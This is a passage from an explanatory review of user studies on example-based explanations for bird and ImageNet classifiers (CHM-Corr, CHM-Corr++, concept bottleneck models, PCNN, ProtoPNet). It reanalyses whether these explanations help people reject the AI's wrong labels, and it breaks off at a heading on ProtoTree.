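The comparison between CHM-Corr and no explanation is less reliable than the one between hidden and visible boxes, because each type of explanation in the 2022 experiment came with its own classifier. In the 2021 experiment, every group judged labels from the same network. The 2022 classifiers made different mistakes and measured confidence differently. ResNet-50 computes a probability, while the other classifiers count votes.

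ResNet-50 was often confidently wrong. Among the wrong bird labels that the no-explanation group judged, 354 of 900 had a confidence score of 75% or more. For CHM-Corr users it was only 53 of 885. People seldom reject a label when the screen says that the AI is almost sure, so the no-explanation group had a harder set of mistakes to catch. Nguyen and colleagues give the results separately for each level of confidence:

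| Confidence in the wrong label | No explanation: rejected | Plain neighbours: rejected | CHM-Corr with boxes: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35% | 75.00% of 82 | 52.03% of 142 | 76.73% of 171 |
| 35–75% | 48.90% of 464 | 31.70% of 672 | 50.89% of 661 |
| 75% or more | 23.65% of 354 | 12.70% of 71 | 16.22% of 53 |

At low and medium confidence, CHM-Corr users' correct rejection rate was only about two percentage points higher than that of people who saw no explanation. At high confidence it was lower, though this is based on just 53 judgements. If the no-explanation group had seen the same mix of low, medium and high confidence scores as CHM-Corr users, and had kept its own rejection rate at each level, its overall correct rejection rate would have been about 52% instead of 41%, which would remove almost all of CHM-Corr's 12-point lead.

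The adjustment also affects right labels. CHM-Corr was often right with a middling score, which makes people hesitate. With CHM-Corr's mix of scores, the no-explanation group would have accepted about 82% of the right labels, compared with the 85.99% that CHM-Corr users accepted. That estimate depends heavily on 83 judgements of ResNet-50 labels with medium confidence. If it is accurate, CHM-Corr users did slightly better overall because they accepted more right labels, rather than because they rejected many more wrong ones.

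This correction is rough because the same score doesn't correspond to the same accuracy in both models. Across the test set, about 6.5% of ResNet-50's labels with a score of at least 75% were wrong, compared with 1.6% of CHM-Corr's. The photos within each level also differed. A cleaner experiment would have shown every group the same photos and labels, with the same confidence scores.

The correction makes the result for plain neighbours look worse. At every level of confidence, people who saw plain neighbours rejected fewer mistakes than the no-explanation group, by 11 to 23 points. With the same mix of scores as the neighbour group, the no-explanation group would have rejected about 51% of the mistakes, compared with 33.22% in the neighbour group. The gap is therefore about 18 points, up from eight in the raw figures.

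### Why people rejected more labels

The patch-based explanations led people to reject more wrong labels. One of the two reasons the researchers proposed is that the neighbours were more varied, which left more room for doubt.

To check this, Nguyen and colleagues measured how different the five neighbours were from one another. On LPIPS, where higher values mean more visual variety, the average was 0.712 for plain neighbours, 0.768 for EMD-Corr and 0.764 for CHM-Corr. Results on a second measure were similar. However, they measured this only on photos where every user of plain neighbours had accepted the AI's mistake and every CHM-Corr user had rejected it, so the difference may not hold for bird photos in general.

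The hidden-box groups are a better test of this explanation, and their results count against it. They also saw the more varied photos, but their correct rejection rates were only two to six points higher than with plain neighbours. Variety may contribute, but it can't account for the 15-point gain with the boxes.

The other proposed reason is that the boxes sometimes landed on visibly irrelevant patches, which made people doubt the AI. This explanation fits the hidden-box result better. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) confirms that CHM-Corr sometimes uses the background, or parts of the bird that don't help to identify it, so a user who sees a box around leaves has good reason to trust the label less.

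A badly placed box is evidence of a poor comparison, but the label may still be right. All three people who judged a correctly labelled California gull rejected the label. The classifier had not marked the wingtips, and the black tips of the legs were hidden. Two people rejected the correct label on a magnolia warbler whose striped belly had no box. In other cases the photo was too poor for anyone to see the important features. Irrelevant boxes help people tell right labels from wrong ones only if they are more common on the wrong ones. Otherwise they make people more suspicious of all labels.

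A simpler possibility is that the boxes make people look more closely. In one trial, both the plain classifier and CHM-Corr labelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw the boxes rejected it. Comparing the birds part by part may have revealed a difference that the others missed when comparing whole photos. The researchers picked this case because it showed the effect, so it isn't evidence of how often the effect occurs.

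People couldn't reliably tell some pairs of species apart, whatever they were shown. A box around a wing or a beak doesn't show a novice which differences matter. When the AI called a great grey shrike a loggerhead shrike, 20 people accepted the mistake with CHM-Corr's boxes and 19 without them. Fifteen CHM-Corr users accepted the AI's label of "western gull" for a California gull.

### Everyday objects need no boxes

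On ImageNet, people without explanations had the highest overall accuracy, 81.56%. They were far better than any other group at rejecting wrong labels:

| What people saw, ImageNet | Wrong rejected | Right accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70.28% | 92.06% |
| Plain neighbours | 56.19% | 94.53% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 59.80% | 94.72% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 63.14% | 93.59% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 58.66% | 95.98% |
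| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 59.82% | 94.65% |

The boxes made much less difference here than with birds. They raised correct rejection by about three points for EMD-Corr and one point for CHM-Corr. Most people know what a clock or a hen looks like, so they need little help finding the relevant part.

Differences in confidence scores can't explain this result, though they may explain the bird result. The mix of low, medium and high scores on wrong labels was similar for the no-explanation, plain-neighbour and CHM-Corr groups, and people without explanations rejected more mistakes at every confidence level. The gap was largest at high confidence, where people without explanations rejected 54.79% of the wrong labels, compared with 24.01% for people with plain neighbours and 34.80% for CHM-Corr users.

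One mistake shows how examples can lead people to accept a wrong label. Both ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr labelled a tow truck "cab". All six people who saw no explanation rejected the label, but three of the six who saw EMD-Corr's neighbours, with or without boxes, accepted it.

This contradicts the 2021 experiment, in which neighbours seemed to help with ImageNet photos. The change of classifier is a likely reason. In 2021, the neighbours weren't used to choose the label, so they could look obviously wrong, like the lorikeets beside the bee-eater. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier chooses the label from its neighbours, so even its mistakes usually come with convincing examples. If so, an explanation that faithfully shows how the AI decided may also be the one most likely to mislead. This account is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of neighbours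 and the use of altered photos in 2021.

The reference labels were also better in 2022. The researchers used the revised ImageNet-ReaL labels, which allow several correct answers for one photo, and removed photos that also appeared in the training set. Even so, four people were marked wrong for agreeing that a laptop was a "notebook". Among the photos that misled most of the people who judged them, the largest group showed dogs, cats and other carnivores, the part of ImageNet most like the bird task.

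### Do people and the AI do better together?

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that people and AI working together were more accurate than either alone, which would be complementary performance. They didn't have people and the AI work as a team. They estimated the result from the judgements that they had already collected, by assuming that the AI handles the photos it is confident about and passes the others to a person:

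team accuracy = X × AI accuracy + (1 − X) × human accuracy

With CHM-Corr and a confidence cut-off of 45%, the AI classifies the 87.04% of bird photos that score at or above the cut-off and is right on 89.63% of them. People were right on 63.58% of the photos below the cut-off. The combined accuracy of the AI and people is therefore 0.8704 × 89.63% + 0.1296 × 63.58% = 86.25%.

CHM-Corr alone, with the same kind of automatic cut-off as in the dog experiment, scored 85.48%, so adding people gained 0.77 points. People judged 13% of the photos, so their accuracy on those would need to be about six points higher than that of automatic rejection to produce this gain.

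The team without explanations scored higher, at 87.45%. ResNet-50 was the better classifier to begin with, so this is weak evidence about how useful the boxes are. People in that team were right on only 59.27% of the photos they received, a smaller share than in the CHM-Corr team. By the published figures, automatically rejecting all the labels on those photos would have been right about 61% of the time, so the people seem to have added nothing. Someone who only wants the most accurate bird identification would still choose ResNet-50 over CHM-Corr.

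Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that adding people had a negligible benefit for birds, at 0.02 points, compared with an average of 2.11 points for ImageNet. On ImageNet too, the most accurate team had no explanations. People can add something when they recognise an object that the AI doesn't, but they have much less to contribute on birds.

Even CHM-Corr's 0.77-point gain may not be real. The formula uses people's accuracy from an experiment in which half the labels were wrong, and wrong labels tend to have low scores. In the no-explanation group, 91% of the judgements below the 55% cut-off (298 of 329) concerned wrong labels, whereas only about 61% of ResNet-50's labels are wrong among ordinary bird photos below that cut-off. The human accuracy in the formula therefore mostly reflects how well people reject wrong labels, and hardly reflects how often they would reject right ones. CHM-Corr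 users saw only nine right labels with a score below 35%, and accepted four. If they were as suspicious of such labels in ordinary use, their accuracy on the photos passed to them would fall, and a six-point drop would cancel the gain.

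## Letting users choose the patches the AI compares

People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes sometimes rejected a correct label because no box marked the feature they needed to check. One remedy is to let users choose which patches the classifier compares. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) built a version that does this, CHM-Corr++, and found it made almost no difference to people's accuracy. A larger experiment from 2026 let people correct a list of features that an AI had detected in photos of sparrows. The results were a little more encouraging, but the best of them depend on who chose to make corrections.

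### From summer tanager to cardinal

In CHM-Corr++, the user clicks on the 7 × 7 grid to choose which patches the classifier should use. The software re-ranks its 50 candidate photos using only those patches, then shows a new label and a new set of marked photos. The user can try as many selections as they like.

In the researchers' main example, the input image shows a cardinal. CHM-Corr at first used only patches on the bird's body and labelled it a summer tanager, which is also red. When the user selected patches covering both the body and the beak, the label changed to "cardinal". The participant still has to accept or reject the original label, so the new one is a strong hint to reject it.

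The hint can also be wrong. CHM-Corr correctly labelled one bird a rufous hummingbird, but a user's selection changed the label to "Anna hummingbird", which gave the user a reason to reject a right answer. For a chipping sparrow, the label changed from Baird's sparrow to clay-colored, then vesper, then Savannah sparrow, all wrong. Sometimes none of the 50 candidates belongs to the true species, so no selection of patches can produce the right label.

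### Almost the same accuracy

Because the interface was complicated, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 18 people who knew machine learning, most of them master's and doctoral students. The participants worked in batches of 20 photos, drawn from 600 CUB-200 photos, half of which CHM-Corr had labelled correctly. They completed 28 batches with fixed explanations and 42 with the interactive version, making 1,400 decisions. With the interactive version, they changed the patches 1.93 times per photo on average, so they typically saw about three labels for each.

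| Version | Overall accuracy | Right accepted | Wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed explanations | 72.68% | 85.21% | 60.13% |
| Interactive | 73.57% | 86.79% | 59.39% |

The difference in overall accuracy was far from statistically significant (p = 0.749), but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Based on how much scores varied between batches, the true effect on overall accuracy could plausibly be anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about six. For the correct rejection rate, the margin is about eight points either way. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat the 70 batches as independent when only 18 people produced them.

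Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Most CUB-200 birds are large and central in the photo, so the classifier usually picks sensible patches without help. And when no set of patches lets the classifier identify a bird, users can't fix the error by choosing different ones. Both are plausible, and the first is a reason to try the tool on cluttered scenes.

The result also fits earlier experiments outside image classification. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let people change the facts of a case and watch the AI's prediction change, for instance its prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. In the reoffending tasks, participants who could do this found the AI's help more useful than participants with fixed explanations did, but they were no more accurate and were more likely to name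 age and race as important.

### When the label changed and when it stayed the same

Nguyen and colleagues then sorted the interactive decisions by what happened to the label:

| Original label | After the user's selections | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right one | 62.11% |
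| Wrong | Became right | 65.43% |

When the user's changes left a wrong label in place, people rejected it 52.55% of the time, little better than chance. When the changes corrected the label, people rejected the original 65.43% of the time, so they still accepted the wrong label in more than a third of these decisions.

People seem to have treated any change in the label as a reason for doubt, whether or not the original label was correct. They rejected correct original labels 9.20% of the time when the label stayed the same and 24.79% of the time when it changed, a rise of about 16 points. For incorrect original labels, the rise was 10 to 13 points.

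A label that stays the same when users choose the patches deserves some trust. If the five outcomes cover all the decisions, the averages imply that about a quarter of the right labels changed, compared with between 50% and 70% of the wrong ones. But at CHM-Corr's ordinary accuracy, users' selections would change roughly 220 right labels in every 1,000 bird photos and at most about 120 wrong ones, so someone who rejected every label that changed would reject more right labels than wrong ones.

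Repeated agreement can also seem like stronger evidence than it is. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019), 12 pathologists used an earlier tool to search for past cases that resembled a prostate tissue image. They could crop the image to the region that mattered, or mark useful results to get more like them. Some felt reassured when each new search returned more cases with the diagnosis they had in mind. The pathologists trusted this tool more than an ordinary search tool and found its results more useful, but there was no significant difference in the accuracy of their diagnoses. Cai and colleagues warn that confirmation bias may lead users to search only for evidence that fits what they already believe.

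CHM-Corr++'s answers for different patch selections aren't independent, because every selection ranks the same 50 candidates. If most of those candidates belong to the wrong species, the user may get the same wrong label from many selections, which can feel like several separate checks giving the same result.

However, the breakdown can't show that a stable label caused people to accept more mistakes, because users chose the patches and the five outcomes involved different photos. A wrong label may stay the same because the bird closely resembles the predicted species, which would make the mistake hard to spot with fixed explanations too. Also, a user who knows that the beak matters is more likely to select it and get the right label, but might have rejected the original label anyway.

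The same pattern could appear if interaction had no effect and the outcomes merely separated easy birds from hard ones. It could also appear if stable labels reassured people, changed labels raised doubts, and the two effects cancelled out. Either would explain why the overall correct rejection rate was so close to the rate with fixed explanations. A better test would replay the same selections to new participants and show the resulting labels to only a random half of them.

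### Correcting the features the AI detected

Users can't tell from a changed label alone why it changed. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people explored mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Some versions let them edit parts of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, and watch the prediction change. Half found this overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before trying another. The study did not measure whether they became better at judging the AI's labels.

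A concept bottleneck model gives the user something more definite to check, because it first detects a short list of named features and then chooses a label using only those. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested one that distinguishes Le Conte's sparrow from the similar Savannah sparrow.

The model gives each of six features a score cᵢ between −1 (absent) and +1 (present), and multiplies each score by a learned weight wᵢ:

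probability of Savannah sparrow = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

If the probability is at least 50%, the label is "Savannah sparrow". In the invented example below, the weights are +1 for features that point to a Savannah sparrow and −1 for those that point to a Le Conte's sparrow.

| Feature | Weight | AI's score | Score after one click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
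| Warm-coloured chest | −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Plain sides | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Crested head | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| White throat | +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Striped chest | +1 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

At first s is −0.2, which gives a 45% probability of Savannah sparrow, so the label is "Le Conte's sparrow". The user sees that the chest is striped and clicks that feature. This raises its score to +1 and s to 1.0, and the label changes to "Savannah sparrow" with a probability of 73%. The user's correction counts for more than the AI's intermediate scores because a click always sets the feature to fully present or fully absent.

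This gives users a more direct way to fix a mistake than choosing patches does. When the researchers gave the model the reference features for 59 test photos, all of which showed every relevant part of the bird, it labelled every bird correctly. CUB-200 assigns these features to whole species, so every Savannah sparrow has the same list, which makes the result less impressive. Still, the result means that the model's mistakes come from detecting features wrongly, which a careful user could notice.

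### Did correcting the features help?

Bogani and colleagues recruited 551 people online and kept 342 after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly left the page. All participants saw three example photos of each species, then classified ten birds without feedback. The AI classified eight of the ten correctly, which is much closer to ordinary use than the even split between correct and incorrect labels in the CHM-Corr++ experiment. There were only two possible species, so choosing the other one amounted to rejecting the AI's label.

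One group worked without AI, one saw only the AI's label, one also saw the detected features, and one could click those features to change them. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns and could be off by up to five points because of rounding.

| What people had | Overall accuracy | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
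| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed features | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and clickable features | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Both groups that saw features were significantly more accurate than people without AI. But the one-point difference between fixed and clickable features was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that interaction itself made people more accurate overall.

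For the wrong labels, the AI appears to have misled people and clickable features appear to have undone part of the harm, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Each person saw only two wrong labels, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of ten points.

The results look better for people who used the feature. In the clickable group, 30 of the 86 participants never clicked anything. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 65% on the AI's mistakes and 86% overall. The overall figure is significantly higher than with the label only, but still not significantly higher than with fixed features. People were right in 88% of trials where they clicked at least once, compared with 79% of trials where they didn't. They were more likely to change features that the AI had detected wrongly (33%) than those it had detected correctly (5%).

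As with CHM-Corr++, these comparisons depend on what participants chose to do. People who click may be more careful, and someone who notices a striped chest may already know which sparrow it is. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. In a companion experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and removing those who never clicked brought no comparable improvement. Their tables weaken that argument, because the results improved with emails too. Compared with people without AI, the clickable group had 1.65 times the odds of a correct answer before the exclusions and 2.04 times after. With birds, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. The improvement was larger with birds, but much of it could still come from keeping the more careful participants.

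The email experiment also suggests that features must be easy to check. Its features included "time pressure" and "operational tone", which are more subjective than a white throat. Decisions were no more accurate in trials where people clicked a feature (82%) than in trials where they didn't (83%). However, seeing fixed features helped people resist the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they decided correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

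Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had earlier tested correctable features with 12 participants trained in dermatology and 104 lay Blackjack players. The Blackjack players who adjusted features agreed with the AI more often but were not significantly more accurate. In the sparrow task, clicking may have made people slightly less impressed by the AI. Those who clicked gave it lower ratings than people who saw only the label on whether it could outperform a human novice.

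## Examples from five likely species instead of one

Choosing patches or correcting features takes effort and works best for users who already know what to look for. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues tried a simpler change, still showing five photos but taking each from a different likely species. People who saw these photos caught more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes as people who saw five photos of the predicted species. They also rejected more correct labels, and it isn't clear whether they noticed real differences between the species or only became more doubtful.

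### How the software picks the rivals

If the AI calls an elegant tern a Caspian tern, a user who sees only photos of Caspian terns has no reason to suspect a better answer. To show alternatives, the software takes the few species, out of 200, to which the classifier gives the highest confidence scores. For each one, it finds the training photo nearest to the input image by L2 distance. Nguyen and colleagues call these photos probable-class nearest neighbours, and used five when showing them to people. The user would then see one photo of a Caspian tern and, if the AI had ranked the elegant tern among its top five species, one of an elegant tern.

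The five likely species usually include the true one. On the CUB-200 test photos, ResNet-50's first choice was correct 85.86% of the time, its first two choices included the true species 93.10% of the time, and its first five included it 97.48% of the time. So when the first choice was wrong, the second was right about half the time, and the top five included the true species about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of those cases, all five photos would show the wrong species. Even when the AI's first choice is right, four of the five photos show other species, chosen because they look like the input image.

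### Using the same photos to correct the AI

The photos can also help the AI. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network, an image comparator, to score from 0 to 1 how likely two photos are to show the same species. It relates the 49 patches of each photo to one another and to the patches of the other photo, then computes the score from the result.

For each training photo, the researchers made ten pairs with the nearest photos of the same species. They made nine more with lookalikes, taking the nearest photo from each of the other species in the classifier's top ten. The 5,994 training photos gave 113,886 pairs. During training, a score s has a cost of

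−log(s) if the two photos show the same species, and −log(1 − s) if they don't.

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the species match but 2.30 if they differ, so the network learns to avoid confident mistakes. The comparator was right on 94.44% of test pairs, half of which were from the same species.

To correct the classifier, the software compares the input image with one photo from each of the ten likeliest species and multiplies two numbers:

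new score = classifier's confidence × comparator's score

In one of the paper's examples, the input image shows a lazuli bunting, which the classifier had ranked third. Its top five choices were:

| Species | Classifier's confidence | Comparator's score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 8.6% |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 15.7% |
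| Florida jay | 1% | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Tennessee warbler | 0% | 0.00 | 0.0% |

The comparator gave a near-zero probability that the input image and the indigo bunting, the AI's first choice, showed the same species, so the lazuli bunting moved to the top.

The method improved ResNet-50 on birds, on the 196 car models of the Stanford Cars dataset and on Stanford Dogs, though the gain for dogs was small:

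| Photos | ResNet-50 alone | With the comparator | Reduction in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.83% | 88.59% | 19% |
| Cars | 89.73% | 91.06% | 13% |
| Dogs | 85.82% | 86.31% | 3% |

Multiplying the two numbers works better than using the comparator alone, which would have lowered accuracy on dogs to 83.39%. With ten comparisons per photo, a single false match can put an unlikely breed at the top. Multiplying makes this less likely, because a breed with 1% confidence cannot score above 1%.

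Weaker classifiers gained more accuracy. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, instead of on a large collection of wildlife photos, improved from 62.98% to 74.46% on the 200 species. However, classifying 1,000 bird photos took 65 seconds with the comparator and 9 seconds without it. Skipping species with less than 1% confidence reduced the 65 seconds to 29, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The comparator succeeds because, unlike a novice looking at the same photos, it has been trained to tell which differences matter. When the researchers instead chose whichever likely species had the photo with the highest cosine similarity to the input image, accuracy on birds fell to 60.20%. Training on lookalikes also mattered, since a comparator trained on randomly chosen wrong species raised the classifier's accuracy to only 86.55%.

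### People rejected more labels, right and wrong

Nguyen and colleagues tested lay volunteers from their own institution on 300 right and 300 wrong labels from the corrected bird classifier. Each person judged 30 labels. Thirty-three people saw five photos of the predicted species, and 27 saw one photo from each of the AI's top five species. (The appendix gives 35 and 25, but the numbers of recorded answers fit 33 and 27.)

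| | Five photos of the predicted species | One photo from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

This comparison is fairer than the one between different explanations in the 2022 bird experiment, because both groups judged the same AI on the same pool of photos. The differences are also too large to be explained by chance. Given how much scores varied between participants, the true gain in the correct rejection rate is probably 19 to 35 points, and the true fall in the correct acceptance rate is probably 5 to 17 points.

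The ten-point gain in overall accuracy slightly overstates the benefit. By chance, 53% of the labels judged by the group that saw one species were wrong, compared with 50% for the other group. People who saw one species did very badly on wrong labels, so the extra ones lowered their average. If exactly half the labels had been wrong for both groups, they would have scored 56.6% and the other group 64.5%, a gap of about eight points.

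Up to 18% of the corrected classifier's recorded mistakes could be right answers, because some reference labels in CUB-200 are wrong. These labelling errors affect both groups, so they can't explain the difference between the two.

People who saw only the predicted species accepted 77.72% of the wrong labels, a higher rate of over-reliance than the 66.78% that Nguyen and colleagues found with plain neighbours in 2022. The 81.5% quoted in *PCNN* is the 2022 rate for all labels, and the equivalent rate in the newer experiment is 85.15%.

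Over-reliance may have been higher partly because the comparator had already corrected many of the classifier's mistakes. The mistakes it failed to correct may have been harder for people to catch too. Nguyen and colleagues found that the birds in wrongly matched pairs, such as a black tern and a least tern, often looked very similar.

### Contrast or doubt?

The researchers attribute this to contrast, because people can compare the input image with the rival species and see which fits better. But the new display added four rival species, replaced five photos of the predicted species with one, and showed by its variety that the AI's answer was open to question. Any of these changes could make people reject more labels.

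Saying "no" more often at random can't explain the whole result. If the people who saw one species had randomly changed "yes" answers to "no" until they accepted only 79.78% of the correct labels, they would have rejected about 32% of the wrong ones. People who saw five species rejected far more, 49.31%.

But people may have doubted selectively, rejecting the labels that already looked least convincing without learning anything from the rival birds. They could have relied on the AI's confidence, rejecting labels with low scores and accepting those with high ones. According to the appendix, the researchers did not display confidence scores for the classes, yet the sample screens show the AI's confidence in its label, including 10% for a painted bunting and 100% for an indigo bunting.

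Breaking down the AI's mistakes by whether the true species was among the five photos would help to settle this. The comparator only reorders the classifier's top ten species, so the true species can have been shown for at most about 88% of the mistakes. If people benefited from contrast, they should have rejected wrong labels more often when the true species was shown. If the variety merely made them suspicious, showing the true species should have mattered much less. Another test would be to keep the photo of the predicted species and replace the other four with photos of birds that look nothing like the input image.

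The fall in correct acceptance is easier to understand, because a single photo can't show how much a species varies with age, sex and season. If the AI correctly labels a young gull but the one photo of that species shows an adult, a photo of a similar young bird of another species may look like a better match. Five photos of the predicted species would be more likely to include a young bird. Showing two photos from each of two or three likely species might be a good compromise, since when the AI's first choice is wrong, its second is right about half the time. The experiment did not test other arrangements.

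The study also had no group that saw the label without examples, so the new display may have helped people, or it may only have spared them the harm of seeing five photos of the wrong species. In the 2022 experiment, people without explanations scored 65.50% overall, slightly more than the 64.58% here. That comparison is rough, because those participants also had six reference photos of the predicted species and judged a different AI. It is still a reason not to assume that showing examples from five species is better than showing no examples.

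The participants were also a narrow group, all volunteers from one institution. The researchers asked them to do their best but did not screen out careless answers. They counted only people who finished all 30 questions, which could distort the comparison if more people gave up on one display than on the other. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that showing several possible classes could make users less confident in urgent, high-stakes decisions. Even with careful users, the display would cause more errors than it prevented at the AI's ordinary accuracy, as CHM-Corr's boxes did.

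### Similar to the network or similar to a person

*PCNN* describes itself as the first work to report that examples from several classes help users decide. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) had already given people one example from each class in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, but they did not compare this with giving examples from the predicted class only. They asked crowd workers to tell butterflies from moths, and healthy chest X-rays from those showing pneumonia. They hid the AI's label, so people had to decide from the two examples.

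The results depended heavily on how the software measured similarity. An ordinary network learns to separate butterflies from moths, and it can do so using details that people don't notice. Its nearest butterfly may therefore look nothing like the input image to a person. To correct this, Liu and colleagues showed 80 people a reference photo r with two others and asked which looked more like it. They trained a network to classify the photos and match these 4,000 judgements at the same time. For each judgement, the network incurred a cost of

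max(d(r, chosen) − d(r, other) + 1, 0)

where d is the L2 distance between two photos' vectors. If the chosen photo is at a distance of 3.0 and the other at 3.5, the cost is 0.5. It falls to zero once the chosen photo is closer by at least 1. Training therefore moves photos that look alike to people closer together.

About thirty people tried each kind of example with the butterflies and moths:

| Examples shown, one from each class | Butterfly or moth: correct | Chest X-ray: correct |
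|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest, network trained on people's judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

With butterflies and moths, the ordinary network's nearest neighbours were worse than random examples. This may be partly because the network had only two classes to separate and could discard almost everything else about the insects. A network that distinguishes 200 bird species has to keep more detail, so its neighbours may look more sensible. Still, the photos in *PCNN* were chosen using a classifier's own vectors, and nobody has shown whether rivals chosen to match human judgements of similarity would help people catch more mistakes on birds.

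Liu and colleagues also tested a version that paired the nearest example from the class the AI predicted with the farthest example from the other class. With the network trained on people's judgements, people were right 97.8% of the time on butterflies and moths and 90.0% on X-rays. This pairing pushed people towards the AI's answer, which raised their scores because the AI was right about 97% of the time. It would also push them towards the AI's mistakes, and the researchers do not recommend it. A display can include a rival class and still be one-sided if the rival photo is a poor match. The *PCNN* display avoids this by taking the nearest photo from every class.

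Comparing evidence for two close classes can be difficult even when the user only has to guess which one the AI chose. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people input images with typical patches for each of the AI's two likeliest classes, and asked which class the AI had chosen. Each person answered 20 questions about birds, and together they were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were not asked whether the AI was right, so the result doesn't show how well such a display would expose mistakes.

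### Showing the difference itself

A user shown a photo of a rival species still has to find the feature that separates the two species. CHM-Corr's boxes don't show it, because they mark matching patches. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to mark the patches that differ. The software takes a photo of the rival species and tries replacing each patch of the input image's internal representation with each patch of the rival photo's. It keeps the replacement that most increases the rival species' probability, then repeats this until the classifier changes its answer.

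In Goyal and colleagues' main example, the classifier recognises a crested auklet, and the rival is a red-faced cormorant. The software marks both beaks because giving the auklet the cormorant's beak would shift the classifier's output towards "cormorant". A heatmap of the auklet alone might also highlight its neck or crown, even where the two species look similar. Goyal and colleagues also used the marked pairs to teach people to tell bird species apart, and found that learners did better with them than with training examples alone.

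Two real photos also differ in pose, light and background. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, removed most of these distractions by generating the second picture from the first. Their software averages the vectors of the photos in each class and adds the difference between the two averages to the input image's vector:

new vector = original vector + ω × (average of the other class − average of this class)

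The number ω sets the strength of the change. An image generator then redraws the photo from the new vector, keeping the rest as close to the original as it can. When it turns a monarch butterfly into a viceroy, a similar-looking species, a black line appears across the wing while the butterfly stays in the same position.

People who trained with these pairs were significantly better at telling the classes apart than people who trained with unpaired photos. This supports the idea that contrast can teach novices which details matter. But the learners in both teaching studies were practising telling classes apart, not deciding whether to trust an AI's label. If the correct species isn't in the pair the AI offers, a clear picture of how the two differ won't reveal it.

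## Prototype patches and what bird app users prefer

Some classifiers compare every new photo with a fixed set of learned patches, or prototypes, whereas CHM-Corr searches individual training photos for matching patches. In an interview study, users of a bird identification app liked prototype explanations best. But in a test of people's decisions, those who saw prototypes accepted more than half of the AI's wrong predictions.

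### How ProtoPNet recognises a woodpecker

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier modelled on the way a birdwatcher might explain an identification: this head looks like the head of that species. For CUB-200 it learns ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a vector, which the network compares with the vectors of the 49 patches in the input image. If d is the L2 distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

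similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the two are identical. If ε is 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. It then adds up the scores, s, for each species, using learned weights, w:

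species total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀s₂₀₀₀

The model predicts the species with the highest total. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others, then pushes the negative weights towards zero. Each species' total therefore depends mainly on its own ten prototypes.

In Chen and colleagues' main example, the input image shows a red-bellied woodpecker. Its head scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head, and its wing scores 4.392 against a prototype of the wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the total for red-bellied woodpecker.

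Training also shapes the prototypes by penalising the network when a photo has no patch close to a prototype of its own species, and when a patch lies close to a prototype of a different species. The software then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species, so that users can see it as part of a real photo. With these constraints, a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-34 was right 79.2% of the time on cropped bird photos, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary network.

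ProtoPNet predicts the species with the highest total match score, even when that species is wrong. A user who sees only the predicted class's prototypes gets one-sided evidence, as with examples drawn only from the predicted class.

### How ProtoTree uses missing features

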